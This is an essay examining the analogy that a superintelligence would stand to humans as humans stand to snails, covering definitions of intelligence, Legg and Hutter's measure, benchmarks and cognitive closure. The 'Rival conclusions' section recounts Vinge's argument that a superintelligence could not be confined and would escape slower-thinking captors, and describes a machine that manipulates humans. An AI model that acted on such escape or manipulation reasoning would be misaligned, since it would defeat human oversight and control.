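# Can humans imagine or judge an intelligence far beyond their own? The snail analogy and the arguments built on it

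## The snail analogy and the arguments built on it

The snail analogy is the claim that a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human one, would be to people what people are to a snail or some other simple animal. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have used it since at least the early 1990s, usually to argue that people could not understand such a mind. Some infer from the analogy that the mind would be impossible to control. Others conclude that nobody could build it, that the idea is meaningless, or that nobody has grounds for fear or hope about it. Other versions use goldfish, ants, mice, rabbits or chimpanzees, and the snail version seems to have no identifiable originator.

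### Intelligence and superintelligence

Nobody has settled what intelligence is. The psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that measurable intelligence was simply what the tests tested. The essayist Brock (2026) recounts in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions from experts. Muehlhauser (2012) offers a workable one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, corrected for the resources it uses. The correction matters because two agents may achieve the same goals while one uses much more computing time.

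In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. He was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition can be met only if the machine can explain something useful and people can follow the explanation, which later writers who use the animal comparison deny.

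The definition of superintelligence now in general use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to any mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), instead requires a superintelligence to be flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable. One avoidable mistake would disqualify a system under Zenil's definition, but not under Bostrom's. Bostrom's definition concerns only performance, and it doesn't specify how large the gap must be beyond "greatly" or whether people could follow what such a mind was doing.

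### Vinge's wall and Urban's staircase

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, did much to link superintelligence with unknowability. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce minds greater than human within thirty years, and used the word "singularity" for the point at which people's old models of the world stop working. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into this problem, because the more carefully they extrapolated, the more they felt "an opaque wall across the future". He based his comparison with animals on the speed of problem-solving. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, he argued, while humans can run through what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would differ from humans much as humans differ from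 the lower animals.

Vinge made the claim many times, with varying strength. In a 1995 conversation with *Wired* magazine, archived by Elon University, he called things past the singularity "completely unknowable" and said the closest analogy was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. He told the interviewer Blaschke that the world after the singularity was intrinsically unknowable to people living before it. *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998) described the likely change as about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added a goldfish in brackets, with a smiley. In a 2008 interview that Orban published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge said a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

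When a group of futurists challenged him in 1998, Vinge defended a milder version of his claim, that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against the economist Robin Hanson, who held that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version, but he found it increasingly plausible that the conscious, deciding part of a superhuman being is not much deeper than a person and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was by then mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he kept using the word. Anyone who cites Vinge for the view that people can know nothing about a superintelligence is relying on his interviews and hunches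 rather than on the weaker claim he was ready to argue for.

Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, drew the comparison as a staircase of biological minds in *The AI Revolution* (2015), with ants low down, chimpanzees a little below humans, and empty steps above. Urban wrote that a chimpanzee can get used to people and skyscrapers but will never realise that people built the skyscrapers. Speeding up its brain thousands of times would not help (Vinge had said much the same of a dog's mind run very fast), because it lacks the mental modules behind complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. A machine two steps above humans would be as far from them as they are from chimpanzees, and humans could not understand its abilities even if it tried to explain them. A machine near the top of the staircase would be as far above people as people are above ants, and could spend years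 trying and failing to teach them the simplest part of what it knew. Urban expected an intelligence explosion to take machines beyond the highest step in the drawing.

The explanation doesn't quite fit the staircase picture. A staircase has one dimension, but a mind may have or lack separate modules for language or planning, and the next mind up need not differ from humans by having more modules of the same sort.

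### The argument in steps

With the particular animals taken out, the argument runs like this:

1. Minds form an order from less to more intelligent, and there is much room above humans.
2. A superintelligence could be as far above humans as humans are above a snail.
3. A mind that far below another cannot comprehend it.

Therefore humans could not comprehend a superintelligence.

The argument assumes both that minds can be put in a single ranking and that this ranking extends far above humans. Such a ranking might exist with humans close to its ceiling. There might also be plenty of room above humans in memory, speed and breadth of knowledge, but no single ranking, in which case "as far above" has no definite meaning.

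As written, the premises establish slightly less than the conclusion. If a superintelligence *could* stand that far above humans, then humans would be unable to comprehend some possible superintelligences, but not necessarily all of them. A machine that beat every human at physics, business and persuasion would meet Bostrom's definition even if it were closer to humans in intelligence than humans are to chimpanzees. To cover every superintelligence, the argument needs another premise, that any mind past the human level would keep improving until the gap was as large as the one between humans and snails. Urban supplies this premise by appealing to an intelligence explosion. Bostrom seems to expect something similar. Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015), which discusses Bostrom's book of the same name, reports his view that the gap would resemble the one separating both Einstein and the village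 idiot from a mouse or a bacterium. These are forecasts about how AI will develop, and they do not follow from the meaning of "superintelligence".

The claim about comprehension generalises from cases where the weaker mind is an animal. A goldfish may fail to understand an interview simply because the gap in intelligence is too large, in which case humans would also fail to understand a mind far enough beyond their own. Or it may fail because it lacks something humans have, such as language, which humans would still have when faced with a greater mind. Hanson's reply to Vinge relies on humans having crossed some threshold of that kind.

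The snail analogy also treats the weaker mind as fixed. At a conference in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity", since he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to see clearly what was going on. In the interview with Orban, Vinge granted that his claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way. Snails can't do this, and neither could a person who declined the enhancement, so the argument would still apply to that person.

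### Five senses of "comprehend"

"Comprehend" covers at least five abilities: imagining what it is like to be the stronger mind, recognising that it is stronger, predicting it, checking its answers, and understanding its reasons. A mind can have some of these and lack others, as a dog does with its owner.

A dog presumably cannot imagine being a person who reads novels and worries about a mortgage. It is harder to say whether it recognises its owner as more intelligent, although a dog that fails to open a door and then stares at its owner is at least treating the owner as someone who can do what it cannot. It predicts well, within limits. It knows from the sound of the lead that a walk is coming, and from the travel crate that a trip to the vet is, but it will never foresee that the family is moving to Canada. It can also check some of the owner's work. Although it could never open a tin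 of meat, it can tell at once whether the owner has succeeded. At the vet's, it does not understand at all why someone it trusts is holding it still while a stranger sticks a needle in it.

Hal Finney drew a similar distinction to criticise the insect version of the analogy when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's claim on the Extropians email list. He first stated the analogy as an inference that because insects have essentially no understanding of humans, humans can have none of their successors. He then objected that insects probably have no understanding of anything. A fair comparison must rest on something insects can do, such as use the working model of their surroundings that evolution built into them. That model is often good enough for dealing with humans. A butterfly that flees large animals will escape some of the people who want to catch it, and lice, fleas and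 cockroaches have thrived around humans while predicting very little of their behaviour. By the same analogy, people might predict a few simple things about a far stronger mind.

Finney's conclusion is modest and the reasoning mostly holds up, but it offers little reassurance. Natural selection adapted cockroaches to living with humans over many generations, as those that misjudged humans died. Even so, their model of humans doesn't prepare them for a new insecticide. People meeting a superintelligence for the first time would not have had those generations of trial and error.

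The familiar versions of the analogy use the word in different senses without distinguishing them. Urban's chimpanzee fails to recognise that anybody built the skyscraper. Vinge's opaque wall represents a failure to predict. His goldfish fails to understand what is going on, as do the people Urban's machine tries to teach. Readers can easily mistake evidence of one of these failures for evidence of all five. But someone could accept that no human will ever know what it is like to be a superintelligence and still expect to be able to check its arithmetic.

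### Rival conclusions

The most common conclusion is that a superintelligence would be dangerous and beyond control. Vinge argued in 1993 that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also thought it would be hopeless to confine one. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the readers would surely find a way out over years of their own time. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) traces the gorilla comparison to a 2015 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, in which Bostrom said that intelligence gives humans their power over other animals and that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith recalls being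 bitten by his pet rabbit and notes that a tiger's bite would have killed him. He expects that living with AI will be like sleeping next to a tiger for the rest of people's lives.

None of these arguments needs the premise about comprehension. People understand tigers fairly well, but tigers are still dangerous. Vinge's prisoners think like any reader, only faster. The sceptic Maciej Cegłowski, summarising the fear in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), describes a machine with goals of its own that manipulates humans or uses their bodies as raw material, so the danger lies in its goals and its power. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that intelligence lies beyond scientific understanding but still treats superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer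 makes a narrower argument that does depend on incomprehension. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he argues that a superintelligence would have options that no human could have dreamed of and that human concepts fit badly, so people would find it hard to instruct sensibly even if it were willing to obey.

Optimists use the same analogy. Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the investment company SoftBank, told South Korea's president in December 2025 that AI would become 10,000 times smarter than people, which he took to be the gap between a person and a goldfish. "We become fish", he said, according to RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025). Son expected the machines to look after people as people look after pets, and pointed out that machines do not eat protein. The president replied that he was now a bit concerned. The way humans treat fish supports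 Son's inference about as well as the fearful one, since people keep some fish as pets and eat others.

People who think nobody can build a superintelligence usually argue for this in a different way. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a complex system, that mathematics offers no general way to model such systems, and that people therefore cannot model human intelligence. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* summarises their case. It shares with the snail analogy the assumption that makers must understand what they make. On that assumption, a snail could not design a person, and people could not design a superintelligence if they cannot comprehend one. Good held a mild form of the assumption, writing in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the designer would need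 to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Anyone who concludes that people cannot build a superintelligence cannot also argue that one made by people would be dangerous, because no such machine could exist.

Critics who think the concept is empty object to ranking minds on a single scale. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, calls superhuman AI a kind of myth and blames the habit of graphing intelligence as a single line, as if it could be turned up like loudness. Brock likewise complains that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also denies that intelligence is a single linear quantity, but it concludes more carefully that very capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.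 So one can reject the single scale and still think that a machine might greatly exceed people at nearly everything. Anders Sandberg, one of the futurists in the 1998 debate, made a different charge of emptiness, against unknowability. He complained that the word ends inquiry in the way that "It is the Will of God" does. Hanson put the complaint to Vinge, who answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition.

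Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, comes closest to the view that confident fear and confident hope are both unfounded. Writing in 2015, he accepted the comparison with a mouse or a bacterium. He objected that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky informally discussed the worst outcomes as likely when their formal arguments showed only that these outcomes were possible. He also thought that nobody could say anything especially confident about the risks of the first machines with human-level general intelligence, because nobody knew what those machines would be like. This ignorance was about future engineering and would shrink as the machines arrived. The comparison he accepted gives his agnosticism little support, because a snail does not come to understand people better by encountering them.

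The physicist Matthew Schwartz thinks scientists should give up hope of understanding in human terms. Researchers distrust AI's correct predictions until someone explains them in simple terms, and he considers that demand short-sighted and anthropocentric. But the predictions he has in mind are testable, so scientists would still check them even after they stopped asking for explanations.

### Illustration and evidence

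An analogy can show that something is possible, or at least conceivable. If Urban is right about the chimpanzee and the skyscraper, some minds are too limited to notice the works of a greater one. It does not follow that humans are in the chimpanzee's position.

Conitzer is unusually open about using his ants only as an illustration. No human can give an example of an option that no human could have dreamed of, so he imagines ants trying to get humans to serve them, and the reader can see what the ants miss. He concedes that the analogy is "very much broken": humans and ants both evolved, people would be making the AI themselves, and real ants could never have brought the situation about. These concessions do little damage to his argument because he uses the ants to show what a certain outcome would look like, but they would seriously weaken an argument that used the ants as a reason to expect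 that outcome.

Brock makes roughly this complaint about the gorilla analogy. He argues that it gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities would make people helpless, or how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who may oppose it. The complaint applies just as well to comprehension. The snail counts as evidence only if whatever makes it fail is also present in the human case. A snail has no language, writing, instruments or colleagues to ask. People trying to understand a stronger mind would have all of these, though perhaps none of them would be enough. More comparisons with snails, goldfish or gorillas will not settle the question, because the weaker mind in each is an animal's. The evidence would have to come from cases in which the weaker mind is human.

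## Whether intelligence is one scale with room above us

The snail analogy assumes that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, with much room above humans. Critics have good evidence that one mind can be better than another at some abilities and worse at others. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is compatible with this evidence because it requires much less than a single scale. The analogy requires more than the definition does, since it compares the size of the gap between snails and humans with the size of the gap between humans and a superintelligence.

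### Abilities that do not rise together

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly lists eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale, and doubts that anyone can rank them by intelligence. Zoologists have measures for many kinds of thinking, but none for overall intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

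The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make the objection more exact in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. To measure how well a system achieves goals with a single number, someone must list the goals and environments, decide how much each counts, test the system on all of them and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no list or weighting is the correct one. For any scoring method, another will be about as plausible and give a very different total. People cannot sense electric fields in water or survive in the deep sea, so they would do badly on a test designed by a dolphin. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because language models already score above the human average on them, and even if IQ goes with wider abilities in people, that link may not hold for other species or for machines.

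The choice of formula also affects how current AI systems score. Averaging lets a great strength make up for a great weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead penalises uneven abilities, and finds that the usual averages probably inflate the general intelligence of leading models. It concedes that no single number, including its own, fully captures general intelligence.

How closely different abilities vary together is partly an empirical question. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes an analysis in which a researcher named Krakauer treated 39 AI models like people taking 14 tests. Up to early 2024, a single factor accounted for as much as 92% of the variation in scores, so a model that did better on one test usually did better on the rest. The share fell to roughly 64% as models specialised in reasoning appeared, and performance on reasoning tests began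 to trade off against performance on execution tests. A single scale therefore summarised AI models well at first but does so less well now. Even the 92% figure applies only to those models and tests, and would not help place an animal such as a squirrel on the same scale.

### Ahead on every count

Even so, "smarter than humans" still means something. If a machine beats the best person at each of a hundred abilities, it comes out ahead however those abilities are weighted. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. If the list includes both remembering acorns and doing algebra, squirrels and people are unranked because each does better at one of them. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" describes something close to a lead in every ability.

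The critics seem to understand the idea well enough to make forecasts about it. Kelly predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that no one system will do everything better, just as no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. He relies on an engineers' rule that nobody can optimise everything at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI systems are much more likely to have a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities than to be superior at virtually everything, because their architectures are so different from those of brains. That difference is a good reason to expect gaps in a machine's abilities, but a weaker reason to think engineers will never close them.

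Whether one agent can lead another on every count depends on what the list contains. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the list includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent is ahead of another across the whole list. For any agent and any rival, they construct a "buddy" environment that runs normally until the two first act differently, then gives the agent the maximum reward for ever and the rival nothing. Most such environments interest nobody, so the words "of interest" in Bostrom's definition exclude them, but this makes the list depend on what people find interesting.

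The larger problem for the snail analogy is that a partial order contains no distances. Even if people are ahead of snails, and a machine is ahead of people, in every domain that people care about, the two gaps may not be equal or even comparable. The claim that a superintelligence would be *as far* above humans as humans are above a snail requires a numerical measure of those gaps.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

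The most ambitious attempt to supply such numbers comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies and programs without favouring human senses or human culture. They describe an agent and an environment that exchange signals in turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. An agent's intelligence is then

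Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments in a very large set.

- π is the agent. The formula takes account only of how it acts after each possible history, so π may be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment, including the goal, which the rewards express. The set contains every environment that a computer could simulate, chance events included, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
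- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it, while a random string of the same length has a very high one.
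- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because the set of environments is infinite. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. Agents that guess the simple continuation do well under the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

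A toy example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. It has three environments and two agents. One environment rewards pressing the left button, another rewards alternating between left and right, and a third rewards winning at chess. The generalist agent learns simple patterns but plays chess badly, while the specialist plays perfect chess but does little else well.

| Environment | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
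|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/16 (4 bits) |
| Alternate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/16 (4 bits) |
| Chess | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1/32 (5 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |

With A as the reference machine, the generalist scores 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.006, or about 0.56. The specialist scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.031, or about 0.18. Legg and Hutter likewise give a low rating to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in the rest.

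The measure can also rank agents that nobody can imagine in detail. Legg and Hutter start with a simple learner that records which action led to a reward after each observation. It can't learn to alternate between actions because it doesn't take its own last action into account. A second learner records more of the recent history and can learn this, and a third also plans two rewards ahead. Each can exploit the regularities the previous one could, and more, so it generally scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score by construction. It considers every environment in the set that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

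If human behaviour is computable, it follows that there is room above humans. Leike and Hutter note that no computable agent reaches AIXI's score, although computable agents can come as close to it as one likes. Some computable agent must therefore score higher than every human, and the proof doesn't require anyone to imagine how that agent thinks. However, the agent could be a table of AIXI's moves up to some point, too large for anyone to build. The proof also doesn't show how far above humans the agent would score. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how a human would score, and wonder whether a brain so specialised for human senses might do worse than some learning algorithms.

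Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything. A tester can only estimate them by sampling environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to turn the definition into a practical test. It describes the measure as computable only asymptotically, meaning that estimates approach the true value but may never reach it.

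The choice of reference machine causes more trouble. Machine B in the table has chess built in, so describing chess takes only one bit, while each button game takes four. The generalist now scores about 0.19 and the specialist about 0.53, which reverses their order even though neither agent behaves differently. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine alters complexities by a limited number of bits. But each bit doubles or halves a game's weight, so a four-bit difference makes chess count sixteen times as much.

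Legg and Hutter knew about this and expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later showed that it can matter a great deal. Given an AIXI designed for one machine, they construct another that puts nearly all the weight on a single environment, where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to perfect reward. AIXI then scores almost nothing. By a similar construction, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they could not offer a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and an earlier attempt by Markus Müller had failed.

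Even with a natural reference machine, the measure would be badly suited to comparing humans with their superiors. Nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. A mind that surpassed people only in complicated environments would score almost no higher than they do. Adding up weighted environments also presupposes that they are comparable, according to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), and the critics deny that they are. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, the formula is an unusually principled Model X, and changing the reference machine produces a Model Y. The formula therefore gives no fixed meaning to "as far above humans as humans are above a snail".

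### How much room there is

Even without a single scale of intelligence, we can ask how much better than people a mind could be at particular things, and in what way. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom's book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so fast that the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves with more minds or better organisation. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third form, quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

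Only the quality form clearly resembles the relation between a person and a snail. A person could follow the thoughts of a fast but human-like mind from a written record, though reading it might take several lifetimes. A collective of human-level minds could produce work that nobody could understand as a whole, even if somebody could follow each part.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines a superintelligence as a system that would at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system would also need no more than about a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit keeps the experts from building a superintelligence and handing it the problem. Legg and Hutter co-wrote the paper, which uses their measure of intelligence as a loose guide while allowing that real systems may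 have uneven abilities.

They think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least where many systems work together. A program can read several books in seconds, hold far more in working memory than a person can, and run faster on faster hardware. Its operators can copy it along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share what each of them learns. More computing power increases all these advantages, and brains have nothing equivalent. But signals can't travel faster than light, experiments on living things can't be rushed, and some problems need more computation than anyone could ever do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adds that no machine will compute anything that an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory could not. Greater intelligence could at most do some computations with less time or memory, which could matter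 a great deal in practice because people never have unlimited time.

Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, and some facts about brains seem to favour his suggestion. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators on how thin an axon, the fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals, can be. The valves that start the signals sometimes open at random, and a thin axon has too few of them for the errors to cancel out. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than a hundred times a second. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster, and the brain already uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit.

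But these limits apply to nerve cells. Evolution has to work with parts that are half a billion years old, whereas engineers can use different ones. If human brains are close to the best that nerve cells can do, people are unlikely to become much more intelligent by growing better brains, but machines made of other materials may still have plenty of room to improve.

The pseudonymous DragonGod makes a different argument for a low ceiling in the LessWrong post *why do people think humans are stupid*. DragonGod suspects that the median human is closer to the best physically possible mind than to a honeybee. The main reason is universality, the idea that a person with enough time, paper and computers can learn anything that any mind can learn. If so, a superintelligence would have more speed, memory and attention than people but no new kind of thought. DragonGod also expects that many useful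 problems grow exponentially harder with size, so even large increases in computing power would bring only modest gains.

Several commenters replied that differences of degree can be enormous. One, tailcalled, pointed out that a person knows a few subjects and does one task at a time, whereas an AI might master all the subjects and work on millions of tasks at once. John Wentworth imagined a medieval lord who watches someone make gunpowder and has no idea what is going on, although the two brains are of the same kind. Another commenter observed that cutting one's rate of mistakes from 5% to 0.000001% would make much more complex plans possible. A plan of a hundred steps, all of which must succeed, works about 0.6% of the time at the first rate and almost always at the second.

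Dave Lindbergh argued that humans are probably about as unintelligent as a species can be and still have a civilisation, because people built civilisations almost as soon, by evolutionary standards, as they were capable of it. This is a good reason to think that humans are near that minimum. It doesn't show how intelligent a being could be, though it would be quite a coincidence if the upper limit were close to the minimum.

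DragonGod and the commenters are partly answering different questions, since DragonGod mainly asks what a mind could ever understand and the commenters mainly ask what it could do. Someone who accepts universality can agree that a superintelligence might defeat people as easily as people defeat ants, but still deny that it would have thoughts that people could never understand.

People also disagree about how wide the human range is. Bostrom suggests that Einstein and the village idiot are almost level compared with a mouse. If so, machines should pass quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Slate Star Codex cites evidence gathered by a researcher named Katja that in field after field, computers took decades to get from mediocre human performance to the level of a genius. That counts against treating all humans as a single point on the scale, but the speed of progress depends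 on effort and funding as well as on the size of the gap.

### Tests that run out

Researchers have to measure machines near and above the human level with tests that people have written, and these tests have a top score. In recent years AI models have come close to the top on many of them, according to the International AI Safety Report, which Genewein and colleagues cite. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. At its launch, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). A perfect score would therefore show that a machine had caught up with people on these tasks, but a machine far ahead of them would get the same 100% as one that had only just caught up.

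Humanity's Last Exam draws its questions from specialists in many disciplines, so no one person could answer most of them. The best score on the full set was 8% when Phan and colleagues described the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), and scores have since risen well above that. An exam like this can show that a machine knows more than any individual, but it can't test for knowledge beyond what the question writers had between them. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as scores approach the top, because a machine that is right where the key is wrong loses marks.

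Comparisons between systems don't have the same limit. If two programs play a hundred games of chess, the result shows which is stronger even if nobody knows the best moves, and a later program can beat the winner. Elo ratings, which turn such results into numbers, have no maximum. Ratios of time or cost have none either, since one machine can take a tenth as long as another, or a thousandth. For tests with a maximum, Genewein and colleagues recommend "benchmark stitching", which combines results from different models and tests. A harder test can then extend the scale once systems reach the top score on an old one, though somebody still has to write the harder test.

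A comparison also needs some way of deciding who did better. In chess, the rules determine the winner, but when two systems produce rival proposals for, say, reforming a tax, people have to judge which is better. Once they can't tell, the comparison stops being informative.

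## Whether some thoughts are closed to human minds

The snail analogy treats a wide enough gap in intelligence as a barrier to comprehension. It therefore rules out a machine that beats people at everything they care about but thinks only thoughts a patient person could follow. More time wouldn't help the snail, because it can't form the concepts it would need. The analogy holds only if humans have a permanent incapacity of the same sort. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that they do, mostly with consciousness or physics in mind.

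### The case for closure

In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn called this incapacity *cognitive closure*, by which he meant that a type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory.

Closure depends on the mind. A property closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and the property of being an electron is presumably closed to monkeys, though people can learn about it at school. Electrons are no less real or natural because monkeys can't think about them. Closure is also much stronger than ignorance. Aristotle had no concept of an electron either, but he had the type of mind that could have learned it. Either closure or ignorance could produce a long record of failure, and McGinn himself calls such a record suggestive but hardly conclusive.

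McGinn drew on earlier work by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that every finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be thoughts people are "unequipped to think". He called this condition epistemic boundedness and considered the idea of a mind without it incoherent. Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He considers such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology, since the brain is an organ and every organ can do some things and not others.

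Chomsky (2014) begins *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* with Descartes's observation that ordinary language use is innovative without bounds, and he says the same of thought. This is compatible with some thoughts being closed to human minds, just as a list of even numbers can go on forever without including 7.

Fodor's argument applies to every finite mind, including a superintelligence. It gives no reason to think that the machine could have every thought humans can have and others too. The two minds might have the same limits, or each might have thoughts that the other could never have. For the snail analogy to hold, there must be truths that the machine can grasp and humans can't, and they must matter so much to the machine's conduct that nobody could make sense of that conduct without them.

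McGinn does name a specific truth that he thinks is closed to humans, namely how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain this, but that humans cannot form the concept of that property. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also thinks that anyone who had the complete theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience of echolocation would understand what that experience is like. But people can't form the concept of that experience, just as a man blind from birth can't form the concept of seeing red. So people can't have the complete theory, at least for bats.

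The weak point is the assumption that a theory must convey the experiences it explains. Thomas Nagel, who wrote the well-known essay on what it is like to be a bat, was more hopeful. He believes that reality may contain properties humans can never grasp. But according to McGinn's notes, Nagel did not think this put the mind-body problem beyond us, and he speculated about an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences in terms open to physical analysis.

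Even if McGinn is right about bats, the closure he describes concerns what it is like to be another creature. People might still follow a superintelligence's reasons for moving a factory, even if it had experiences they could not imagine, or none at all. McGinn's later account of human understanding, which he called the CALM conjecture, suggests that they could. He proposed that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, and that this method does not work for consciousness. A computer program consists of simple operations that combine according to exact rules. If McGinn is right about how people understand things, human minds are equipped to understand programs, though a program may be far too large for anyone to get through.

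### Wolpert's ants

David Wolpert's *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) makes a much broader case. In a companion essay, excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute, where he is a professor, Wolpert considers his dog. The dog can fetch a ball, but he suspects it cannot imagine that its food comes in a can made from processed rocks, or that machines made from similar rocks draw the white lines in the sky. The dog doesn't know that these ideas exist. Wolpert wonders what ideas are beyond him in the same way.

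He starts with the evolutionary argument that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given humans only the abilities that were useful enough on the African savanna to justify that energy. If a full science of reality needs an ability that was useless there, humans probably lack it. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, which he takes as a sign of how little mental capacity selection favored.

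Wolpert recognizes that this reasoning would also have predicted, wrongly, that humans could never discover the Standard Model of particle physics, since that was useless on the savanna too. He suggests that tools, writing and culture reinforced one another and extended human thought far beyond what survival required. But he doubts that this process has added any new *kind* of ability to the few that people started with. Compared with everything there is to know, he says, the advance from hunting to physics may be small.

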